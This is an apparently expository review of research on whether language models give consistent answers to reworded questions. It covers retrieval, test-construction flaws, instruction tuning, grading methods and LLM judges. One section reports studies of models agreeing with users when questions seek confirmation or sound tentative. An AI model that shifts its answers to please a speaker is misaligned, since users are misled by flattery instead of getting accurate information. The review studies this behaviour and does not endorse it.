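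Atlas-large, with 880 million parameters, has 77% agreement, 81% accuracy and 47% strict accuracy. Hagström and colleagues describe its advantage over Atlas-base as 3% per doubling, but it is 2.7 times as large as Atlas-base, so the gain is closer to two points per doubling. With only two sizes, it is hard to tell whether Atlas benefits more from size than LLaMA does.

### Where Atlas still disagrees

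When Atlas-base receives the same relevant passages for every wording of a question, 21% of its answer pairs still disagree, compared with 26% under normal retrieval. Differences between the retrieved passages therefore explain only about a fifth of the disagreement. Identical text is also not enough by itself to make the answers consistent, since Atlas-base does about as badly with irrelevant passages as with none.

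Rewording a query changes which passages the retriever returns. On average, two wordings of a query share 51% of their retrieved passages, while queries about different subjects share almost none. The 51% figure is a lower bound on how similar the evidence is, because different passages can state the same fact. Pairs of wordings that receive the same answer share somewhat more passages (53%) than pairs that receive different answers (45%), but the correlation between overlap and agreement is only 0.16.

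Hagström and colleagues also counted how often each candidate answer appeared in the passages, and ranked the candidates from 0 (most frequent) to 1 (least frequent). Atlas-base's answers had an average rank of 0.06 when it answered two wordings the same way and 0.19 when it didn't. The correct answer was also less prominent when the model's answers differed, with an average rank of 0.13 compared with 0.05. So Atlas tends to be inconsistent when the Wikipedia passages support the right answer less strongly, although its reader may also sometimes go against good evidence. These are correlations, and some facts may be harder for both the retriever and the reader.

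*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports similar results from a newer experiment, which tests Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on paraphrased questions and uses an LLM judge to compare the answers. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, agreement is 77.8% when the system retrieves passages separately for each wording and 88.5% when it uses the same passages for all of them. The retriever therefore accounts for about half of the disagreement on TriviaQA, a larger share than for Atlas. On HotpotQA, whose questions also have short answers, agreement rises from 62.5% to 71.9%, so most of the disagreement remains. Neither experiment samples answers at random, so sampling noise can't explain the remaining disagreement.

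### Effects of how the test is built

Some of the measured inconsistency comes from ParaRel itself. Hagström and colleagues looked at four features of the test that might affect agreement. Twelve of the 30 relations have overlapping answer options, such as "Christian", "Christianity" and "Catholicism". Six have unidiomatic templates, such as "[X] is [Y] citizen", which produces "is France citizen". Three have answers that don't fit the sentence grammatically, often because an article is missing. In nine relations, more than a fifth of the subjects resemble their answers, as in "Nokia N9 is produced by Nokia".

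The table gives pairwise agreement with and without each feature. The first row compares different relations, so other differences between them may also affect agreement. The other rows compare cases within the affected relations.

| Feature | LLaMA-7B, with / without | LLaMA-65B, with / without | Atlas-base, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping answer options | 63 / 69 | 67 / 74 | 73 / 75 |
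| One of the two templates is unidiomatic | 56 / 76 | 62 / 77 | 68 / 83 |
| Answer doesn't fit the sentence | 45 / 66 | 43 / 68 | 60 / 74 |
| Subject's name resembles the answer | 87 / 72 | 86 / 76 | 83 / 75 |

The first three features are associated with lower agreement, by as much as 25 points for LLaMA-65B. Agreement is higher when the name resembles the answer, because a model can copy the answer from the question however it is worded. This makes all the models look more consistent than they would on less obvious facts. The difference is largest for BERT-base, which has 79% agreement when the names resemble the answers and 50% when they don't.

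When both templates in a pair are unidiomatic, the published agreement is lower still, at 39% for LLaMA-65B. That figure is probably a mistake, because the published standard deviation across the six relations is 0.69, which is impossible for six scores between 0 and 1. One relation has only one unidiomatic template and therefore no such pairs. If that relation was scored as −1, the other five would average about 67%, and the standard deviation would be close to the published one.

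The larger LLaMA model handles unidiomatic templates better than the smaller one (62% compared with 56%). In the same six relations, agreement between well-formed templates rises by only one point, so size mainly improves tolerance of bad wording here. Size doesn't help when answers don't fit the sentence grammatically, which the scoring method may partly explain. LLaMA has to pick the most likely candidate from a list, so if the right answer is "Sun" and the sentence needs "the Sun", it may choose a wrong answer that fits the grammar. A model that wrote its own answer could add the article.

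LLaMA-65B's answers disagree in 29% of pairs, and the share these flaws cause can be estimated roughly. If its agreement on the 12 relations with overlapping options rose to the level of the other 18, its overall agreement would rise by about three points. Correcting the templates could add at most three more points, since the faulty ones affect only a fifth of the relations, and correcting the answers could add two to three. Some relations have more than one flaw, so the combined gain should be smaller than the sum. The flaws therefore leave at least 20 of the 29 points unexplained, even before removing the easy questions whose answers appear in the subject's name.

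This estimate assumes that the researchers found the important flaws, but their list leaves out "expired at", a ParaRel template that their own paper gives as an example. Still, LLaMA-65B changes 23% of its answers between templates with no identified fault, and it is hard to attribute most of that disagreement to bad wording. Hagström and colleagues also argue that models should tolerate the milder faults. That seems reasonable for a missing article, since a person would still understand the question. It is less clear for overlapping answer options such as Glasgow and Scotland, since both may be right.

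High agreement on this test can also come from guessing. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, put invented names into ParaRel templates so that the models could not have memorised facts about the subjects. They treated a prediction as confident if it was among a model's three most probable answers under at least five wordings. For Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, they collected confident predictions for 2,062 pairs of an invented subject and a relation. A model may, for instance, infer from a Korean-sounding name that someone is a citizen of South Korea. It will then give that answer however the question is worded.

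### Newer base models

No one appears to have repeated this test on newer base models (those without instruction tuning). Saynova and colleagues reuse the templates with Llama 2 to select examples for studying how models work internally, but they don't measure whether larger models answer more consistently. *RoParQ* (2025) includes Llama 3.1 models with up to 405 billion parameters, but it uses multiple-choice questions and measures how much accuracy varies between paraphrases, not whether the answers match.

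*What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* contains the closest later test and introduces its own collection of reworded queries, MyriadLAMA. MyriadLAMA also starts from LAMA's facts, but the models write their answers freely, and the wordings vary the subject's name as well as the template. The comparison by model size uses five hand-written templates for each relation, and the prompt contains four solved examples in the same template as the query.

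| Model | Accuracy, averaged over wordings | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 67.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 70.8 | 43.3 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 77.8 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 73.2 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 82.1 | 46.4 |

Agreement again rises with size within each family, but by less than accuracy does. Agreement is much lower than on the cleaned ParaRel, but the two shouldn't be compared directly. MyriadLAMA keeps relations with several right answers, such as the instruments John Lennon could play, so a model can change its answer and be right both times. Better training doesn't always raise agreement. The smaller Llama 3 was trained on more than seven times as much text as the smallest Llama 2 and is more accurate, but its agreement is slightly lower.

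Without the solved examples, the pattern is less regular. Agreement for Llama 2 is 19.3% at 7 billion parameters, 14.4% at 13 billion and 26.0% at 70 billion. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* concludes that size does not make models more robust in this setting. But the models also differed in how often they followed the instruction to answer in one word, which complicates that conclusion. Llama 2 did so 56% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 32% at 13 billion and 62% at 70 billion, so the three sizes rank in the same order as for agreement. When a base model adds extra words, two answers can fail to match even if they name the same thing, so the agreement figures may reflect the form of the answers as much as the facts in them.

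## Instruction-tuned models and reworded requests

The LLaMA models tested on the cleaned ParaRel were trained only to continue text. Most people use models that have also been instruction-tuned, which should make them depend less on wording. Their training data contain requests phrased in many ways, so a model that reacted strongly to superficial differences in wording would do badly in training. The base versions of Llama 2 often ignored requests to answer in one word, which instruction tuning should also fix.

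The evidence only partly supports this expectation. Tuned models do best with the kinds of phrasing they saw in training, and a phrase that invites agreement can still change many of their answers.

### Rewording the instruction or the question

A prompt for a factual question often contains an instruction and a question. The instruction describes the task and the form of the answer, for example "Answer the following question in one word or phrase". The question asks for a particular fact, for example "What is the place of birth for Anne Redpath?" A researcher can change just the instruction, to "Reply with the answer only", or just the question, to "Where was Anne Redpath born?"

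ParaRel measures whether a model retrieves the same fact when a question is reworded. A model could do this well but be poor at identifying a familiar task from a new instruction, or the reverse.

Instruction tuning probably gives models more practice with new instructions than with reworded questions. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2023) shows examples from the collections used to tune several models. These are templates with a slot for the question, so the text around a question varies while the question stays the same. A model could learn from them that many instructions describe the same task without learning that "place of birth" and "born" refer to the same fact.

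A bad instruction can lower the whole benchmark score because it applies to every question. But rewording the questions one by one may leave the score about the same, because some right answers become wrong and some wrong answers become right.

Studies of instructions mostly report accuracy, which is a poor guide to whether a model gives the same answers. If accuracy differs by five points between two instructions, at least 5% of the answers must have changed, but the share could be much higher. A model that scores 53% under both instructions might get exactly the same questions right each time, or it might get only 6% of the questions right both times and each of the others right under just one instruction.

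### Instructions written by graduate students

Sun and colleagues tested how well instruction-tuned models handle instructions that they did not see in training. They recruited 36 graduate students in natural language processing and asked twelve of them to write an instruction for each task. They compared the resulting 319 instructions with those in the models' training collections.

They used two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects and is the closer of the two to a test of factual knowledge. BIG-bench Lite is more varied, and they used 14 of its question-answering and classification tasks. They always took the option the model scored highest as its answer, which avoided errors in extracting answers from free text.

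The table shows the change in each model's accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers replaced familiar instructions with new ones. Flan-T5, Alpaca and T0++ are instruction-tuned models from three families, and Alpaca is a tuned version of LLaMA.

| Model | MMLU | BIG-bench, question answering | BIG-bench, two categories | BIG-bench, several categories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
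| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | −0.6 | −3.0 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | −0.5 | −3.4 | −2.0 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | −2.2 | −3.3 | −1.4 | −15.7 | −5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | −0.9 | −2.2 | −3.8 | −14.0 | −5.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | +0.2 | +0.7 | −11.4 | −0.6 | −2.8 |

Every model does worse on average with new instructions, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the task. The smaller Alpaca drops from 32.1% to 16.4% when it has to choose among several categories, and T0++ loses most of its points on tasks with two categories. On MMLU, no model loses more than 2.2 points.

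The paper reports larger losses in its text than in its table. The average loss is over five points in the text, while the five averages in the table have a mean of 3.8. For the largest Flan-T5, the loss is 6.9 points in the text and 2.2 in the table. The text may refer to a different selection of tasks, but the table's more detailed figures support a smaller loss.

New instructions also make accuracy less predictable. For the larger Flan-T5 on BIG-bench question answering, the standard deviation between instructions is 1.8 points for familiar ones and 8.5 points for new ones. On MMLU, the figures are only 0.2 and 0.8 points. Most of the other results show the same pattern, although T0++ is about as steady with new instructions as with familiar ones. So instruction tuning may well make a model robust to rewording, but mainly within the range of wordings covered in training.

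Sun and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the small losses on MMLU. They asked the students for general instructions on answering multiple-choice questions, and these probably resembled the ones in the training collections. To check, they compared the vectors that the largest Flan-T5 computes under new and familiar instructions. Of the four task types, MMLU had the new instructions that were closest, on average, to a familiar one, and the types ranked in the same order by distance as by lost accuracy. Across individual instructions, distance and lost accuracy were only weakly related (*p* = 0.08), so distance from the training data explains only some of the loss.

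The students may also have written worse instructions than the people who built the training collections, but one experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. On seven BIG-bench datasets, Sun and colleagues gave the largest Flan-T5 familiar instructions that belonged to a completely different task but asked for the same form of answer. On average, these worked better than correct instructions the model had never seen. The model seems to have used the instruction partly as a familiar cue for the kind of output to produce, and inferred the task from the rest of the prompt.

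Larger models were not clearly less sensitive to rewording. Sun and colleagues repeated the tests with Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters and found that the performance gap between familiar and new instructions did not shrink. In the table, the larger model in each pair loses slightly less, by 0.9 points for Flan-T5 and 0.4 for Alpaca, but these differences are small compared with the variation between tasks. Sun and colleagues leave open whether models with 175 billion parameters or more would be more robust. Adding a solved example to the prompt reduced the sensitivity slightly, as did a training penalty for making different predictions under equivalent instructions.

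The study does not show whether instruction tuning made the models more or less sensitive to rewording. That would require giving the same instructions to the untuned versions, for example by testing LLaMA alongside Alpaca. An untuned model might be worse at the task yet have no gap between familiar and new instructions, because it does about equally badly on both.

The choice of instruction can matter more in other kinds of test. In *RCScore*, Jang, Ahn and Shin rewrote the problems in four reasoning benchmarks in several instruction styles and gave them to ten models. Accuracy shifted by up to 16.7 points, though typical shifts were smaller. Reasoning problems also give a model more opportunities to go wrong than a question about a birthplace does.

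### Base and chat versions of Llama 2

In *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models*, Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty (2024) reword the question and keep the instruction fixed. They take questions from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 built from Wikidata facts, and use ten wordings for each relation, including the original. They measure the popularity of the subject and the answer by the number of views of the relevant Wikipedia pages.

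The tests covered the base versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and the chat versions with 7 and 13 billion. The chat versions had received instruction tuning and further training for conversation. Every prompt contained the same short instruction and 16 solved examples from the same relation. The examples make the comparison between base and chat models fairer because they show a base model what form the answer should take.

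To measure how much the answers vary, Bajpai and colleagues first give each answer an F1 score, which combines the share of the answer's words that are in the reference answer and the share of the reference answer's words that it contains. If the reference is "Edinburgh", the answer "Edinburgh" scores 1 and "Edinburgh, Scotland" scores 0.67. They then calculate the standard deviation of each question's ten scores.

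For questions about who wrote a film's screenplay, this variation rises with popularity in all four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Neither chat training nor almost twice as many parameters removed the pattern. Tuning and size could still make a difference, because a chat or larger model could vary less overall and still vary more on popular questions than on obscure ones. The study didn't include a chat model with 70 billion parameters, so it can't show whether tuning affects a much larger model differently.

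The result appears to conflict with what Elazar and colleagues found for BERT, which was more consistent on facts that it got right at least once. One would also expect a model to know more about popular films and so answer questions about them more consistently. The measure may explain much of the conflict because, like label agreement, it usually treats different wrong answers as the same. Ten different wrong answers about an obscure film will mostly give a standard deviation of 0. If the model answers correctly about a popular film under five wordings and incorrectly under five, the standard deviation is 0.5, the highest possible value. With nine right answers out of ten, it is 0.3. Variation in the scores can therefore rise with popularity simply because the model gets some of the answers right.

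Bajpai and colleagues also examined the models' internal computations, which avoids this problem with the scores. They compared the vectors a model computes for different wordings of the same question, in the part of each layer thought to store facts. In the middle layers, these vectors were less similar for popular questions than for obscure ones. They also found that the models paid less attention to the words naming the subject and the relation in popular questions, and they compare this to muscle memory. Yet the models gave the correct answer a higher probability on popular questions. Elazar and colleagues had found that distances between BERT's vectors were a poor guide to whether its answers agreed, and the same could be true here.

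For the largest Llama 2, Bajpai and colleagues focused instead on whether the model distinguishes similar relations. Its vectors for a film's producer, director, screenwriter and composer were quite similar. Vectors for different relations were also somewhat more similar for popular subjects, though the statistical evidence is weak (*p* = 0.097). If a model confuses these relations, it might name different people when asked "Who wrote this film?" and "Who was the screenwriter?", but the researchers did not test this directly.

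A 2024 paper in *Nature* by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compares more models, from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. It finds that answers become more stable across natural phrasings of a question as models grow and receive further training. The title refers to other problems, since larger and tuned models still make mistakes on questions that people find easy, and they often give a plausible wrong answer where earlier models would have avoided the question. The improvement in stability was also uneven. Some variability remained at different levels of difficulty, so a tuned model may not answer even an easy question consistently.

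This does not necessarily contradict Sun and colleagues' findings. A larger model's answers can vary less across phrasings in general, yet the model can still lose as much accuracy as a smaller one when an instruction is unlike those in its training data. Also, the largest model Sun and colleagues tested had only 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest GPT and BLOOM models.

### Yes/no questions

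In a yes/no question, the model judges whether a proposed answer is right. Two responses are easy to compare, but they are also more likely to agree by chance. Two random answers agree half the time. If a model answers "yes" to 80% of questions regardless of content, two independent answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Agreement on yes/no questions is therefore not comparable with agreement on ParaRel, where a model usually has many candidates to choose from.

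Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, tested open and commercial models on questions reworded in four ways: replacing a word with a synonym, replacing one with an antonym, adding an expression that seeks agreement, or adding a stronger expression of that kind. Many models said "yes" more often when the question sought agreement, and the models were particularly vulnerable to antonyms.

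Antonyms are harder than synonyms because they usually reverse the right answer, though adding a "not" can cancel the reversal. A model that says "yes" when asked whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine should say "no" when asked whether it is shorter. A model that always says "yes" will look perfectly consistent on synonyms but will get one question wrong in every reversed pair, so testing both can reveal a preference for "yes" that synonyms alone would hide.

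Negation causes similar problems in other tests. Earlier work cited by Sun and colleagues found that larger models did worse than smaller ones on negated prompts. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tests models on the ordinary meaning of words, using nine variants of each question, and finds that every model it studies is inconsistent. Adding a negation or reversing the order of the answer options changed some judgments. Models departed from their majority judgment most often on the variant phrased as a question about disagreement. These are questions of interpretation, though, and a model may be less certain about the limits of a word's meaning than about a fact such as the length of a river.

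Takayama and colleagues also find that some of these tendencies are present in pretrained models and that post-training, which includes instruction tuning, doesn't fully remove them. A model can learn to agree with people from ordinary text, where a question such as "It's cold today, isn't it?" usually gets a "yes". Developers' training of models to be helpful may also contribute.

### Wording that seeks agreement

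"Is Glasgow the capital of Scotland?" and "Glasgow is the capital of Scotland, isn't it?" have the same right answer, so by that test the second is an acceptable rewording of the first. But the second also conveys that the speaker believes the statement and expects the listener to confirm it, so it is not a pure paraphrase. It is closer to Bhagat and Hovy's example of a bus that can "cram in" 40 students, where the new wording keeps the basic fact and adds an attitude.

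The added information can give a model a legitimate reason to change its answer. Suppose people are four times as likely to add "isn't it?" to a true statement as to a false one. By Bayes' rule, the phrase multiplies the odds that the statement is true by four. A model that gave the statement a probability of 45% should raise it to 77% and change its answer from "no" to "yes". A person unsure about a fact might also reasonably change their answer on hearing that someone else believed it.

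This defence only works when the model is unsure. If it gave the statement a probability of 1%, the same evidence would raise that to about 4%, and the answer should still be "no". A model gives too much weight to the speaker's opinion if it correctly rejects Glasgow when asked neutrally but accepts it when the speaker seems to believe it. Separating reasonable updating from excessive agreement requires knowing how confident the model was under the neutral wording.

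*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a design that can help separate agreement with the speaker from a preference for the word "yes". It asks each question in five ways. One is a neutral choice between two options, and others ask whether the model agrees or disagrees with the first option. A model that chooses that option should say "yes" when asked if it agrees and "no" when asked if it disagrees, while a model that simply prefers "yes" would say it both times. Another version asks "don't you agree", which the paper describes as ambiguous because it isn't clear what "yes" or "no" means in reply.

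*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) finds that models usually agree more with a speaker who sounds less sure. It compares a tentative ending, "maybe?", with a confident one, "right?", in requests such as "I should go with Luna, maybe?" The tentative version drew more agreement from 103 of the 106 models tested, and the average gap over all the models was 27.3 points. In the other three, the difference was less than three points. These results suggest that the models don't treat the speaker's belief as evidence, because if they did, a speaker who sounded surer should usually persuade them more.

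Part of this gap arises because adding "maybe?" can change the question. The person may only want to know whether Luna is good enough, and it is easier to say yes to that than to say that Luna is the best choice. But the gap was still 20.6 points when the neutral question also asked whether Luna was good enough, so the tentative wording itself seems to make the model more likely to agree. These requests are about what to choose, so the effect might be much smaller for a fact that the model knows.

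Ending a request with a confident "right?" significantly lowered agreement in 35 of the 106 models, compared with a neutral question. These models still agreed more when the request ended in "maybe?", by 14.1 points on average. Compared with the neutral question, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less under "right?" and 14 points more under "maybe?". A model that resists one sort of pressure to agree can thus still be quite sensitive to wording, since becoming more likely to say "no" because a user asks for confirmation is also an effect of phrasing.

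Newer models don't reliably show a smaller gap between the two endings. The correlation between release order and the size of the gap was 0.42, 0.02 or 0.24, depending on how the experiment worded the underlying question. All three are positive, so any trend is toward a larger gap.

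## How grading changes the measured sensitivity to wording

Instruction-tuned models usually write free-form answers, so researchers have to decide which answers count as the same. That choice affects the overall level of agreement, and it can also determine whether agreement for the same set of answers rises with model size or stays flat. A rigid scoring method can also make a model look very sensitive to wording when only the form of its answers has changed.

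### Matching free-form answers

"NYC" and "New York City" are the same answer, but a program that compares strings counts them as different. Giving partial credit for shared words, as the F1 score does, doesn't solve the problem. Compared with "New York City", "NYC" scores 0, while "Kansas City" scores 0.4 because it shares the word "City".

Another option is to accept a list of aliases for each answer. *What's in a Name?* (2021) takes such lists from a knowledge base and finds several ways they go wrong. For instance, a question may ask for a particular form of a name, such as someone's birth name, but a grader using the list would accept the other forms too.

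Whether two answers are equivalent can also depend on the question. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) gives the example of "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers", which are equivalent only if the question already asks for teachers. Comparing these answers without the question therefore can't establish whether they are equivalent.

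### Agreement functions on TruthfulQA

Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, kept the formula for pairwise agreement but replaced the string comparison with an agreement function, which scores how well two answers match. They compared several:

- Lexical overlap measures how many words or names the answers share.
- Paraphrase detection uses a model trained on pairs of sentences to decide whether the answers are paraphrases.
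- Entailment uses a model trained on logical inference to decide whether one answer follows from the other. The same model also detects contradictions.
- BERTScore compares vectors that a language model computes for the words.

The researchers tested four sizes of OPT (a family of base models) and a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on questions from TruthfulQA. This benchmark has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. GPT-3 answered only 100 of them. Other models generated paraphrases of the questions, and 3,962 paraphrases remained after automatic filtering and a manual check, or about five per question.

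The table gives the results with deterministic decoding, as percentages. Accuracy here depends on the words an answer shares with the reference answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Shared words | Paraphrase detection | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 40.0 | 12.0 | 27.7 | 26.1 | 25.7 |
| OPT, 350 million | 41.6 | 12.6 | 17.1 | 18.0 | 23.1 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 36.5 | 12.7 | 30.6 | 23.6 | 29.4 |
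| OPT, 2.7 billion | 35.2 | 11.6 | 37.6 | 27.4 | 28.6 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 59.0 | 30.4 | 62.2 | 42.5 | 11.3 |

From the smallest OPT model to the largest, agreement rises by ten points when graded by paraphrase detection, by one point when graded by entailment, and not at all when graded by lexical overlap. Contradictions become slightly more common. Raj and colleagues conclude that models generally become more consistent with size, but within the OPT family only the paraphrase detection results clearly support this. GPT-3 does better on every measure, but its developers also trained it to follow instructions, so its size may not be the only reason.

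The functions also give very different levels of agreement. For the largest OPT model, 29% of answer pairs contradict each other, but 73% fail the entailment test. The 44% of pairs that make up the difference neither contradict nor entail each other, perhaps because the answers mention different details. How inconsistent the model looks depends on whether those pairs count as agreement.

Three volunteers labelled 903 pairs of answers as consistent or inconsistent to test which function best matches human judgment. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.84. Their labels correlated most strongly with entailment (0.70), followed by BERTScore (0.54), paraphrase detection (0.52) and shared words (0.32). Entailment, the closest match, shows almost no improvement with size among the OPT models. BERTScore is less useful than its correlation suggests,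 because its scores for all five models fall in a narrow range, from 88.8 to 92.3.

Accuracy fell as the OPT models grew, by five points from the smallest to the largest. This is a known feature of TruthfulQA, where larger models of this generation more often repeated common misconceptions. A model can repeat the same misconception under every wording, which may explain why Raj and colleagues found no positive correlation between agreement and accuracy, while Elazar and colleagues found a strong one on ParaRel.

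Random sampling had a larger effect than model size did. It lowered agreement, as measured by paraphrase detection, from 37.6% to 14.2% for the largest OPT model and from 62.2% to 54.0% for GPT-3.

### Instruction-tuned models on the same questions

*Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model and several tuned models. Each question had four rewordings, and each model shortened its own answers to a few words before the comparison.

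The pattern for OPT was similar. As model size increased from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, agreement rose from 4.1% to 24.4% when measured by paraphrase detection, but only from 9.7% to 13.3% when measured by entailment. Accuracy, measured by shared words, fell from 43.3% to 37.8%.

They also grouped each question's answers by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups. With four answers, entropy is 0 if all four mean the same and 2 if all four differ. For the Redpath answers (Edinburgh three times, London once), it would be 0.81. This measure came closest to human judgment, with a correlation of 0.83. Entropy was 1.9 for the smallest OPT model, 1.7 for the largest and 1.4 for text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3, so even text-davinci-003 gave answers with several different meanings to a typical question.

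Larger tuned models weren't always more consistent. Under paraphrase detection, Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters reached 43.6% agreement, compared with 20.7% for Llama 2 with 13 billion. But Flan-T5 had the lowest accuracy of all the models, so its higher agreement isn't a sign of better knowledge.

A further experiment gives a rough idea of how much random sampling affected these answers. The researchers kept the wording fixed and varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Agreement for text-davinci-003 was 82.1% with fixed wording and 53.9% across rewordings. For the largest OPT model, the figures were 32.5% and 24.4%. The smaller gap doesn't show that OPT is less sensitive to wording, because its agreement was already so low with fixed wording that rewording could reduce it only a little.

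### Log-likelihood scoring and LLM judges

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring explains much of the sensitivity to prompts that earlier studies found. They tested seven instruction-tuned models, including four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial models such as GPT-4.1-mini. They used six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each, and deterministic decoding.

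Three of the benchmarks have multiple-choice questions about science: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and the much harder GPQA Diamond. The conventional scoring method, log-likelihood, takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without reading a reply. This can go wrong if the template asks for a sentence such as "I have chosen option [choice]", because the model may assign a higher probability to a reply that begins with other words.

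Hua and colleagues instead let the model write a reply and gave it to an LLM judge, together with the question and the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, this lowered the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates from 0.28 to 0.005. Under log-likelihood scoring, accuracy ranged from 25%, which is what random guessing would achieve with four options, to 90%. The model can hardly have known the answers under one template and known none of them under another. Under the judge, its average accuracy was 90%. (The paper gives the range of the judged accuracies as 0.17. Twelve values with a standard deviation of 0.005 can't be more than about 0.025 apart, so this is probably a misprint for 0.017.)

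The judge also made the ranking of models more consistent across templates. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.15 to only 0.50 on GPQA. The paper's main correlation for GPQA under the judge is 0.90, but that includes the three commercial models, which log-likelihood scoring didn't cover.

A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, a program that simplifies expressions before comparing them gave results about as stable as the judge's. Grading rules are a problem when they miss correct answers, and log-likelihood scoring missed many here.

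Two older models also looked stable when the judge graded their answers. The standard deviation of Llama 2's accuracy fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and that of an early Mistral model fell from 3.9 to 1.0. Hua and colleagues conclude that newer models didn't fix the sensitivity to wording, because most of it had always come from the scoring. This is slightly overstated for Llama 2, whose 1.8 points is still more than the 0.5 to 1.1 points of the newer open models on ARC-Challenge. But the difference between generations is far smaller than under log-likelihood scoring.

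The argument applies to Sun and colleagues' results. They also took the option a model scored highest as its answer, so part of the accuracy their models lost with unfamiliar instructions may come from the scoring. The argument applies less well to ParaRel, where scoring candidate answers does cause some errors, but they seem too few to account for most of LLaMA's disagreement.

### Reworded templates and reworded questions

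Hua and colleagues varied the text around each question but not the question itself. For SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the templates only added a sentence before the question, such as "Channel your inner detective: examine the next question and present your findings." A model can ignore all of these sentences and still answer correctly, so the test provides little evidence about reworded questions.

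Rewording the questions seems to matter more. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) rewords questions from ARC and finds that the accuracy of two models with 7 billion parameters drops by 6 to 10 points. Some of that loss may come from paraphrases that left out something important, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

A steady average can also hide changes on individual questions, as Faghih and colleagues found with reworded questions. The human grading in *Flaw or Artifact?* can be used to check for such changes across templates. For each benchmark, three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The table shows how often a question's grade was the same under every template, and kappa for agreement among the students and between their majority verdict and the judge.

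| Benchmark | Model | Same grade under all 12 templates | Kappa, students | Kappa, students and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% | 0.78 | 0.98 |
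| All six | | 73% | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The grade changed at least once on almost half the GPQA questions, so Hua and colleagues' conclusion from these results that templates have "minimal impact" on correctness is hard to accept for that benchmark. Even on ARC-Challenge, the grade changed on 7 of the 50 questions, although Gemma-2's average accuracy on the full benchmark varied by only half a point. Gains on some questions must have largely offset losses on others.

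Requiring the same grade under all 12 templates is a demanding test. The researchers also report kappa between templates, which can be used to estimate how often two templates led to the same grade. On ARC-Challenge, kappa was 0.77, which implies the same grade about 96% of the time if Gemma-2's accuracy on the sampled questions was near its overall 90%. On GPQA, kappa was 0.67, which implies at least 84% whatever the accuracy was. Most answers therefore kept their grade from one template to another, but a substantial minority of questions got a different grade under at least one template.

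These figures measure label agreement, so they also don't count changes from one wrong answer to another. The 88% for SimpleQA could include many questions to which GPT-4.1-mini gave different answers that were all wrong.

### Judges under reworded instructions

LLM judges are language models too, so their verdicts may depend on the wording of their instructions. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Subasic, Levert and colleagues gave five models the same grading tasks with an original prompt and four rewordings of it. In one task, the judge scored an answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a reference answer.

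On that task, the average kappa between the five prompts was 0.47. When the researchers repeated the same prompt, kappa was 0.89 across their tasks, so random variation doesn't explain the lower agreement between prompts. Human raters who worked from the reworded instructions reached 0.80. Individual judges ranged from 0.20 for a Qwen model to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B.

Rewording the judge's prompt could also change which model ranked higher. On questions from SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension benchmark, four models changed rank in 43.3% of the comparisons between prompts. The test used only 100 answers, so models of similar quality could easily swap places.

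A judge has more room to change its answer on a scale from 1 to 5 than in a choice between right and wrong. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on several tasks. When judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, rewording the instruction lowered agreement by 18.1 points. Reducing the same ratings to high or low shrank the drop to 7.4 points. The low kappa for the five-point scores therefore probably overstates the problem for judges that only decide whether an answer is correct.

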